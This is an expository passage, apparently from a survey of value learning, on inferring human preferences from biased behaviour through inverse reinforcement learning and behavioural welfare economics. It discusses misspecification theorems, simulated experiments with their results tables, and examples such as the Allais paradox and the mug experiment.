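The theorem concerns behaviour, so it might not apply when there is also evidence about how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this idea with a poker example. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, and the hand ends.

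Alice may want money, and call because the cards make her think she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case, she calls because his confidence makes her think he is probably ahead, and she wants him to win a large pot. The two utility functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

If we could read Alice's mind as a program, we might be able to tell the two explanations apart. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half.

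This evidence rules out explanations that no record of Alice's actions could rule out. If her brain clearly represents possible outcomes and compares them, that counts against the indifferent planner. Such evidence should also help with the models in earlier sections, since a brain scan might show whether someone noticed the ice on the road or considered only one outcome of a gamble.

But we understand Alice's program only because its variables have names such as "chance of winning". Brains have no such labels, so a researcher would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, and then which patterns express what the person values. In Peysakhovich's two-system model, even if a perfect brain scan measured how much each system likes the donut, we still wouldn't know whether to satisfy the preferences of the impulsive system or the reflective one. Christiano thinks progress in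 cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

If Alice is human, we would normally just watch her in other games, such as ones where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice, but only because we already assume a lot about how people pursue what they want. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Which ones a system should use is a separate question.

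### Learning how a person plans

If a few assumptions are unavoidable, perhaps a system can learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their opening example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who tried to explain this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

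Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough, because the sign-flipped explanation could still hold in every environment. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the person's utility function in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal.

Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and each move had some chance of slipping sideways. One person planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and the other with foresight, and another was myopic. An overconfident person overestimated the chance of a move's most likely result, and so took risky short cuts. An underconfident person underestimated that chance and took long detours. The researchers also made a noisy version of each person, making 12 kinds in all.

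The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network designed to imitate a standard planning method called value iteration. That method estimates what each square is worth from the squares around it, and repeats this until the estimates settle. The network does something similar for ten rounds, but training can change how it makes each estimate, so it can learn to plan badly in the way a particular person does.

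Under the first assumption, the researchers train the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards until it reproduces the behaviour. They then freeze the network and, for each of 1,000 more examples without known rewards, adjust a guess at the rewards until the network's plan matches what the person did.

Under the second assumption, no real rewards are available. The network first learns to copy a simulated perfect planner. The researchers then adjust the network and the guessed rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour. The network therefore starts close to optimal and moves away only as far as this second round of training takes it.

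They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the results for some of the simulated people and the average over all 12. The first four methods use the same kind of network, and the last replaces it with an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Simulated person | Assumes optimal | Assumes noisy rationality | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Exact planner |
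|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. For the optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, about ten percentage points more than either learned method, although the rewards to be recovered were the same for all three.

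Their conclusion fits the people who made no random errors better than those who did. The exact planner beat both learned methods for all six people without random errors, including the five with systematic biases. It did very badly for four of the six people with random errors, and its overall average was far below those of the learned methods. An exact planner that also allowed for random errors would have been a fairer comparison, but the published results don't include one. For now, Shah and colleagues recommend combining what researchers know about human biases with some flexibility to learn the rest.

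When the researchers dropped the near-optimal start and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. A version that instead adjusted the two in turn scored −3.9%. We would expect both failures from the theorem.

Yet the network trained from scratch was very good at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the person's next move. For the optimal person, the results were as follows:

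| Method | Correct predictions | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The planner and rewards learned from scratch predicted the person's moves best but recovered almost none of their values, while the exact planner predicted worst and recovered nearly all of them. The exact planner's low prediction score may come partly from ties, since several moves are often equally good and a method can't know which one the person will choose. Still, this is the problem Christiano described. The learned planner and rewards predicted well together, but the rewards were almost useless for planning without that planner.

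### Going straight from behaviour to values

If learning a planner is the hard part, a system could skip it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. One part of the network summarises a person's behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

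The method can work even when people aren't trying to do the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target. The demonstrations showed an arm only reaching towards the target, as a person might point, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

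In an easier task, the arm only had to reach a target, and the demonstrations systematically reached for the wrong place. The network still performed well when the error was consistent, because it could learn to reverse it. Random movements hurt its performance more, since they destroy information about the target. Systematic errors cause the lasting mistakes when a model assumes noisy rationality, but here the network could learn the pattern of those errors from the labelled examples.

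Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a version of their method on Shah's grids. For all 12 kinds of people, it came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Shah's method with known rewards. They suspect that their method does better because it never has to learn a planner and then run it in reverse. That supports Shah and colleagues' view that the approximate planner limited the performance of their own methods.

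With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, trained perfectly, the inferred reward provably approaches the average of the true rewards among people who behave in the same way. Suppose that 70% of the people in the training data who eat cake every evening value it at 1, and the other 30% at −1. The network will infer a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for all of them, and a helper using that value will serve them all cake. This would be wrong for the 30% who value cake at −1, but no method could do better on average from this behaviour alone.

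Supervised Reward Inference gets around the theorem by assuming that correct rewards are available for the training tasks and that people behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in training. The robot experiments could meet both conditions because a simulator supplied the rewards. Most experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the robot that had to move an object covered 2% of the distance. When the labels missed situations that the robot later explored, the network sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour.

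Labels are harder to get for real people. Researchers can pay participants according to their score in a game and treat the payment as the utility, or assume that drivers don't want to hit obstacles and estimate their skill from that assumption. But Shah and colleagues say that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what a system learns about their planning in a paid game may not apply to dinner at home. To label the evening cake example, someone would have to decide which people in the training data really wanted the cake.

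*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the earlier methods' assumption that a person's policy is fixed, and lets behaviour change as the person learns. Someone who has just moved to a new town, for example, may choose a bad café because they haven't tried the others. The method still needs an assumption about how the person learns, but the paper describes this as weaker than assuming that the person is noisily optimal or always picks whatever currently looks best.

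## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

Any model of how people plan will be partly false. A diner who gives in to temptation may also be tired, misread the menu or copy a friend's order. Rohin Shah thinks an incomplete model of human biases will still do better than assuming people are optimal, and researchers can improve it as they notice where it fails. He wrote this in a note introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on why a wrong model can do more harm than we might expect.

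### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities of what we observe. With enough data, the setting that predicts best in a well-specified model will usually be the right one, but in a misspecified model the best setting depends on which data we have. Suppose we fit a straight line to the curve y = x². The best line has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 5 between x = 2 and x = 3. We couldn't find the right slope by collecting more points, because the curve has no single slope.

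The same thing can happen to a person's inferred preferences. Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. Suppose a customer prefers cold drinks to hot ones by 2 units on warm days, and hot drinks to cold ones by 2 units on cool days. With α = 1, they buy the cold drink 88% of the time on warm days and 12% of the time on cool days. If four-fifths of the days on record were warm, an observer who ignores the weather infers that the customer prefers cold drinks by about 1 unit. If four-fifths were cool, the observer infers the opposite. If the records also show who wore sunglasses, the observer may conclude that sunglasses make people like cold drinks. That theory would predict sales well as long as people wore sunglasses mainly on warm days, but it would wrongly predict that giving away sunglasses on cool days would increase sales of cold drinks.

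On a short record, a model with the wrong values can predict more choices correctly than a model with the right ones. Suppose a student finds studying dull but does it for 99 days to pass an exam on day 100. A model in which the student enjoys studying predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model in which the student wants to pass, but which wrongly predicts a rest every Sunday, gets about 14 days wrong. If we pick the model with more correct predictions, we pick the one with the wrong values. It will also predict that the student would keep studying if the university cancelled the exam and passed everyone.

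Companies often have short records of many people but rarely a complete record of one person's plan. A course website may log every visit to the notes but not the exam, which students take in a hall.

An observer can also misjudge what the person knew, or what counts as an action. Someone who never touches their savings may have forgotten the password, but an observer who assumes perfect memory would infer that they don't want the money. Someone who hits back at an attacker may be acting on reflex, in which case the blow reveals little about their values. An observer who infers values from video, using software that labels every movement as a choice, has already assumed that reflexes are choices.

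As a partial remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that haven't happened. The sunglasses theory and the theory that the student loves studying would both fail this test. But we rarely have data from situations that haven't happened, and Steinhardt says it is unclear how to train a model to do well in them. Some wrong models would still pass the test. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but would refuse even a treatment that works, because he is sure he would relapse. A model in which he values smoking correctly predicts the refusal.

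### Mistakes that noisy rationality can absorb

Some mistakes in a model are harmless. To find out which, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the planner an observer assumes, f, with the planner the person really uses, g. If the person's utility function is U, the observer sees the policy g(U). With unlimited data, the observer settles on some utility function Û that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner:

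f(Û) = g(U)

The assumed planner tolerates the mistake if every Û that satisfies this equation is equivalent to U. The definition also requires that f would give an answer equivalent to U if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that f cannot produce.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two utility functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

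| Assumed planner | Mistakes it tolerates under the weaker standard | Mistakes it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong α only |

For example, suppose a diner values curry at 3, soup at 2 and a stale sandwich at 0. They choose curry 80% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. A noisily rational diner would choose soup more often than the sandwich. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with α = 1 correctly infers that curry is best, by ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1, but wrongly infers that soup and the sandwich are equally good. An assistant using these values might therefore order the sandwich when the curry runs out.

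The diner who prefers vegetables but eats the donut 7 times in 10 doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because their best option isn't their most frequent choice. By the theorem, noisy rationality gets the best policy right for every possible utility function only if the person's errors never lead them to choose a worse option more often than the best one.

### A discount rate that is slightly off

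In these results, "best" means best for someone with the discount rate and environment that the observer assumes. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a gardener with one bare flower bed can leave it bare, which is worth 0, or plant it now and harvest it a step later. Suppose the gardener discounts exponentially, with a multiplier of 0.90 per step. The table shows four possible gardeners, and what planting would be worth if the multiplier were 0.95 instead.

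| Utility of planting | Utility of the harvest | Value of the plan at 0.90 | Value of the plan at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −92 | 100 | −2 | 3 |
| −902 | 1,000 | −2 | 48 |
| 898 | −1,000 | −2 | −52 |

At 0.90, all four gardeners behave identically and usually leave the bed bare. At 0.95, two of them should plant it and two shouldn't. Researchers call the change from one row to another potential shaping. It picks a number Φ for each situation and replaces the utility of moving from s to s′ with

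U(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the multiplier. The change adds γΦ on the way into a situation and takes away Φ on the way out, so someone who discounts by exactly γ has no reason to act differently. With any other multiplier, the two amounts don't cancel.

Suppose the third gardener discounts by 0.90, but an observer assumes 0.95. The observer infers utilities that make planting worth −2 at 0.95. An assistant that plans with these utilities at 0.95 leaves the bed bare, although the gardener's real utilities make planting worth 48 at that rate.

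Even a small error in the assumed discount rate can cause large errors in the inferred preferences, although Skalse and Abate expected otherwise in their 2022 paper. They prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between utility functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 when their rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true utility functions. This holds for every planner whose behavior is unchanged by potential shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

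A wrong model of the environment has the same effect. In one of their examples, someone crosses a slippery floor. Trying to go right takes them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. Suppose one person values all three moves at 1, and another values going straight right at −1 and each diagonal at 2. Each person's values for the matching leftward moves are the same with the signs reversed. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both people, so they behave the same way. On a dry floor, where they would move straight in the direction they chose, the first would go right and the second left. An observer who is wrong about how slippery the floor is can therefore mistake one person for the other.

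A third theorem concerns small errors in the policy itself, which are unavoidable because an observer sees only a sample of what someone does. With α = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate don't find this worrying by itself, since few people are so nearly indifferent. But excluding utility functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because large numbers can cancel out. For example, a gardener with utilities of −900 for planting and 1,000 for the harvest is exactly indifferent at 0.90.

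These are worst cases, and the harm also depends on how someone uses the inferred values. If the assistant tends the same garden and plans with the same wrong multiplier as the observer, the mistakes cancel out, and the assistant only copies the gardener, leaving the bed bare as the gardener usually would. The mistake matters when the assistant plans for a different garden or tries to correct the gardener's impatience, and those are the main reasons for inferring values.

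### When a small mistake stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a severe failure of inference. In its example, a person picks any number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their preference, ranging from 0 for someone who prefers low numbers to 1 for someone who prefers high ones. The observer assumes the person is noisily rational, sees them choose the number 1 once, and infers that θ is close to 1.

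But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the assumed model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost perfect on average. Yet the choice the observer saw came from one of these people, so the true θ is close to 0 and the inference is as wrong as it could be.

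Hong and colleagues prove that someone could construct such a quirk for any set of recorded choices, as long as actions vary continuously. They don't expect one to arise in practice, because it would have to affect exactly the recorded choices but not nearby ones, which should be about as likely.

Their positive result excludes such cases. It measures the mistake in the model by the divergence between the real probabilities p of a person's actions and the assumed probabilities q:

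divergence = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The result then says that

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c is the minimum rate at which the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the value being inferred changes. As someone's liking for chocolate rises, an action may become more likely at first, but once it starts becoming less likely, it continues to do so. The assumed model therefore fits the data steadily worse as we move away from its best answer. If the divergence is small, the true values fit almost as well as the best answer, so they must be close to it.

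In the donut example, suppose a diner values the vegetarian meal 1 unit more than the donut, and the observer knows the difference is between −2 and 2. With α = 1, c is about 0.105.

| Temptation bonus | Real share of donuts | Share expected without temptation | Divergence | Actual error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31% | 27% | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1.85 | 70% | 27% | 0.40 | 1.85 | 2.8 |

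The bound guarantees that the observer ranks the vegetarian meal first when temptation is weak, but not when it is strong. In the strong case, the observer does get the order wrong. The observer can't use the bound to check the inferred values, because calculating the divergence requires the diner's true values. The bound is useful because it shows that a more accurate model of the person also tightens the limit on the error in the inferred values.

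Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With two actions, utilities between −1 and 1, and multipliers of 0.90 and 0.95, the bound is 40, a hundred times the divergence for the strongly tempted diner.

The condition on c can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a person moving on a grid of nine squares. Going up is the person's best move if a certain prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6 to them, but not if its value is in between. An observer who sees them go up can't tell whether they value the prize a little or a lot.

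### Simulated grids and a crashing lander

Hong and colleagues tested how ordinary biases affect inference by simulating people in three grids. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1, and could get stuck in lava on the way. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some people underestimated that risk and headed for the goal too boldly, while others discounted future rewards too steeply and preferred the nearer stop. The observer assumed that people were noisily rational and tried to infer the goal's value. Small divergences between the observer's model and people's actual behavior led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew gradually as the divergence increased.

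The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how the simulated pilot flew. Some pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with nearly perfect play. The more of the human policy a model contained, the closer the observer's estimate came to the true position of the pad.

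This is a better check than most, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the observer had only one number to infer in each test. The improved models also contained more and more of the players' own policy, which guaranteed that they got closer to how the players behaved. A researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model of a tired, forgetful diner can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

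### Why the two results differ

In the garden example, the gap between the two bodies of work comes mostly from how much the observer already knows. Suppose the observer knows that planting has a utility of −92 and needs to infer only the utility of the harvest, which is 100 for the second gardener. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.90 infers 94.7, about 5% too low. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one answer if the model were right, so they rule out cases where the utilities of planting and the harvest can change together without affecting behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting depends on those cases.

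The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the true and inferred parameters of the utility function, averaged over possible datasets. Skalse and Abate compare how the true and inferred utility functions rank policies, and consider the worst case over utility functions. They object that two utility functions with values near zero can have a very small squared difference and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

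This objection matters even for the well-behaved garden. If an assistant plans at 0.95, it values planting at −2 with the inferred harvest of 94.7 and at 3 with the true harvest of 100, so a 5% error changes its advice. Hong and colleagues concede that some environments amplify small disagreements in this way, which is why their theorem doesn't limit how badly an assistant might perform.

An observer is therefore much safer estimating one or two unknown numbers than a separate unknown for every situation. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible utility functions might help, but only if the true one is among those that remain. They also recommend combining behaviour with other kinds of data and inspecting what a system has learned before relying on it.

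Recent experiments fit both views. Kim and colleagues inferred nearly the same values whether or not their model allowed for limited foresight. But when Banerjee and colleagues left a driver's attention out of their model, they couldn't make up for it, even by assuming that the driver liked ice.

### What a short-sighted driver gives away

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that biases can also help inference, provided the observer models them correctly. In one example, a driver can stay in lane or pull out to overtake. A rational driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out.

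Suppose pulling out gives a driver a brief burst of speed, followed by a delay. A relaxed driver values the burst at −1 and a brisk driver values it at 3, while both value the delay at −5. If they plan ahead, pulling out is worth −6 to the relaxed driver and −2 to the brisk one, so both stay in lane and an observer can't tell them apart. If they ignore the delay, only the brisk driver pulls out, so an observer can tell which is which from a single journey.

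Random errors can be informative too. With α = 1, a brisk driver who plans ahead still pulls out 12% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a relaxed one. Chan and colleagues prove that perfectly rational behaviour can reveal nothing about a person's values in cases where some biased behaviour reveals as much as possible.

To test how common this is, they simulated people in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible utility functions in each. They tried eight departures from rationality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, the observer could learn more from seven of the eight than from rational behaviour, the exception being a bias based on prospect theory. But the comparison used the best strength for each bias, and the observer knew exactly what that strength was. Many other strengths made inference worse. The simulations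 show that bias can make people's values easier to infer, but they don't show whether this holds for real people.

### Whether a rough model is good enough

The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Suppose we add an impatient driver, who values the burst of speed at 9, and that the three types are equally common. All of them ignore the delay, so the brisk and impatient drivers always pull out. An observer watches one driver make the same journey three times. The table gives the observer's average loss, which is −ln of the probability the observer finally gives the driver's true type. Lower is better, and 0 would mean the observer was certain and right.

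| What the observer assumes about the driver | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so keeps the initial probabilities | 1.10 |
| Noisily rational, with α = 1 | 2.28 |
| Counts half of the delay, with α = 1 | 0.64 |
| Ignores the delay (correct) | 0.46 |

The observer who assumes noisy rationality does worse than one who never watched the driver. The first observer concludes that anyone who pulls out three times must be impatient, and puts the probability that the driver is brisk at 0.2%. The observer who thinks drivers count half the delay is also wrong, but does much better.

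In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference. They also found that an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

This supports Shah's view that a rough model of bias is useful if it includes roughly the right bias. A model with the wrong bias may be no improvement, as Peysakhovich found when he applied his naive model of self-control to sophisticated people.

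An observer who isn't sure which bias to expect can consider several. In the driving example, suppose the observer thinks the driver is equally likely to be noisily rational with α = 1 or to ignore the delay completely. The average loss is then 0.60, not far above the correct model's. Evans and colleagues similarly left open whether their walker was naive, sophisticated or neither. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay goes further and expects a sufficiently capable system to keep trying new models until it finds one that fits.

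Choosing the model that fits better would work where the models make different predictions. But on this road, a brisk driver who ignores the delay and an impatient one who plans ahead both pull out, so fit can't distinguish them. The observer would need to see them on a road where pulling out leads to a delay with a penalty of 12, because there the impatient driver would stay in lane and the brisk one would still pull out.

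## Which departures are errors and which are values?

A driver's choice on a second road can show that they give the delay no weight, but not why. They may have forgotten about the delay, which is a mistake, or they may know about it and not mind, which isn't. Their behavior would be the same on every road in either case.

Economists have the same difficulty when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. If someone's choices conflict, they have to decide which ones to count. The usual method in behavioural welfare economics is preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without error. Bias-aware inverse planning does much the same when it separates a utility function from a planner.

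Some departures from the economist's idea of rational choice are easy to classify as errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under different tariffs. Many customers fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and hardly anyone would say they wanted to pay more. Other departures are much harder to classify.

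### Toothache in twenty-five years

Suppose someone discounts the future by 3% a year. An hour of toothache in 25 years matters slightly less than half as much to them as an hour today, so they would accept two hours of toothache in 25 years to avoid one hour now.

The best argument for calling a discount on future pain an error is that a later toothache will hurt just as much, and will hurt the same person. If the person discounts only because they find the future hard to picture, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, the discount isn't a preference.

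Someone may value their future welfare less because they feel less connected to the person they will be at seventy than to who they are now, much as they care more about a sister than a stranger. If they discount at a constant rate, the discounting never makes them abandon a plan, so a critic can't call them inconsistent. The critic has to argue that the preference itself is wrong, and could then say the same about a preference for donuts.

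Hyperbolic discounters contradict themselves, but that doesn't show which of their choices is wrong. As with the phone limits, the earlier choice may be wiser because it is free of temptation, or it may underrate the pleasure of the moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) conclude in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices alone can't determine which one is mistaken.

### Half a million dollars for certain

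In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to which many people give answers that expected utility theory forbids. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this version in 1954:

- **Situation 1:** Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Situation 2:** Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

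Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, but no utility function allows both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of x. Preferring Gamble 1 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1, while preferring Gamble 4 requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

The choices break the independence axiom, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two gambles give the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Savage made this visible by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

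| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks. If we ignore those tickets, Gambles 1 and 3 are identical, and so are Gambles 2 and 4. Anyone who picks Gamble 1 should therefore pick Gamble 3.

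Savage himself had first picked Gambles 1 and 4. After drawing up the tickets, he asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and said he had corrected an error. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, also holds that a consequence common to both gambles should not affect preference.

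A defender of Allais's pattern can reply that the table omits how it feels to draw ticket 1. Someone who gave up a certain half million and got nothing might reproach themselves for years. Someone who drew the same ticket after picking Gamble 4 had expected to get nothing anyway. Suppose x is 1.3 and self-reproach lowers the utility of drawing ticket 1 in Gamble 2 to −3. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.13 + 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.99, slightly less than the certain 1 from Gamble 1, while Gamble 4 still beats Gamble 3 by 0.13 to 0.11, so both popular choices maximise expected utility.

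If this defence lets us add a feeling to an outcome whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice will ever be inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel raise the related problem that if every feature of a decision becomes part of the options, each option appears in only one decision, and a person's past choices no longer provide any guidance.

### A mug worth $3.12 or $7.12

Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for each sum. Every student went home with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that the sellers were thinking about losing a mug, the choosers were thinking about gaining one, and people weigh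 losses more heavily than gains, which is called loss aversion.

It is hard to believe that a few minutes of ownership more than doubled what the mug was worth, and someone who often behaves this way will keep many things they wouldn't have chosen. But parting with something can hurt, and wanting to avoid that hurt is a good reason to ask for more money. The sellers' price was sensible if they would have missed the mug as much as they expected, but if they would have forgotten it by the evening, they overestimated the loss.

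Even if one price is wrong, the experiment doesn't show which. The sellers may have exaggerated, or the choosers may not have properly imagined owning the mug. Asking people later how satisfied they are may not help much, because, as Infante and colleagues point out, their answers depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

### A price from a social security number

Anchoring is the easiest of the four to call an error. Nobody thinks the last digits of their social security number are a reason to pay more for a bottle of wine, yet those digits affected how much people were willing to pay in experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec.

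But there may have been no single correct price for these buyers. Someone who has never tried a wine may be content to pay anything from $10 to $30 for it. When they have to name a figure, the digits push them towards one end of that range. Choosing between those prices by tossing a coin would not be a mistake, so being swayed by the digits need not be one either.

A second defence is that numbers usually carry information. A price tag suggests what other people pay, so starting from it and adjusting is often sensible. But this doesn't justify doing the same with a number the buyer knows is arbitrary.

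### What people would choose on reflection

A natural test is to ask what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to pursue. In *Nudge*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler similarly call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

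This test works well for false beliefs, since someone walking to a closed noodle shop would turn round if they knew it was closed. It works less well for anchoring, because a buyer who learns that random digits raised their offer will probably withdraw it but still won't know what to offer instead.

People disagree about the Allais choices even after reflection. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Some people switched, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted, but Allais's pattern remained the most common. Later experiments with real prizes have given mixed results. Savage and Allais knew both arguments very well and still disagreed, which is evidence against a possible defence of the test, that people would agree if they heard both arguments and had plenty of time.

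People's reflective choices can also depend on when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they decided after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The workers knew what an apple and a Mars bar were like, so more information wouldn't have helped. An observer who wants their reflective choice still has to decide whether to ask after lunch or in the late afternoon.

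Infante and colleagues apply an extreme version of the test to an imagined customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Their SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but perfect knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Yet unless there is a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, he may find neither option better overall. He could then take whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without violating any principle of reasoning.

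If rationality required a person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, and there would be little reason to call that ranking Joe's.

### Choices that no change of frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel avoid asking what an ideal version of someone would choose. They rely on what the person does choose, but count only the conclusions that survive a change of frame. A frame here means any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of choosing, a default or an anchor. Their rule is roughly this:

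x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a worker is choosing a snack to be delivered at a fixed time next week. After lunch, the worker ranks an apple first, chocolate second and crisps third. In the late afternoon, the worker ranks chocolate first, crisps second and the apple third.

| Snacks on offer | Choice after lunch | Choice in the late afternoon | Result under the rule |
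|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate | Apple | Chocolate | Undecided |
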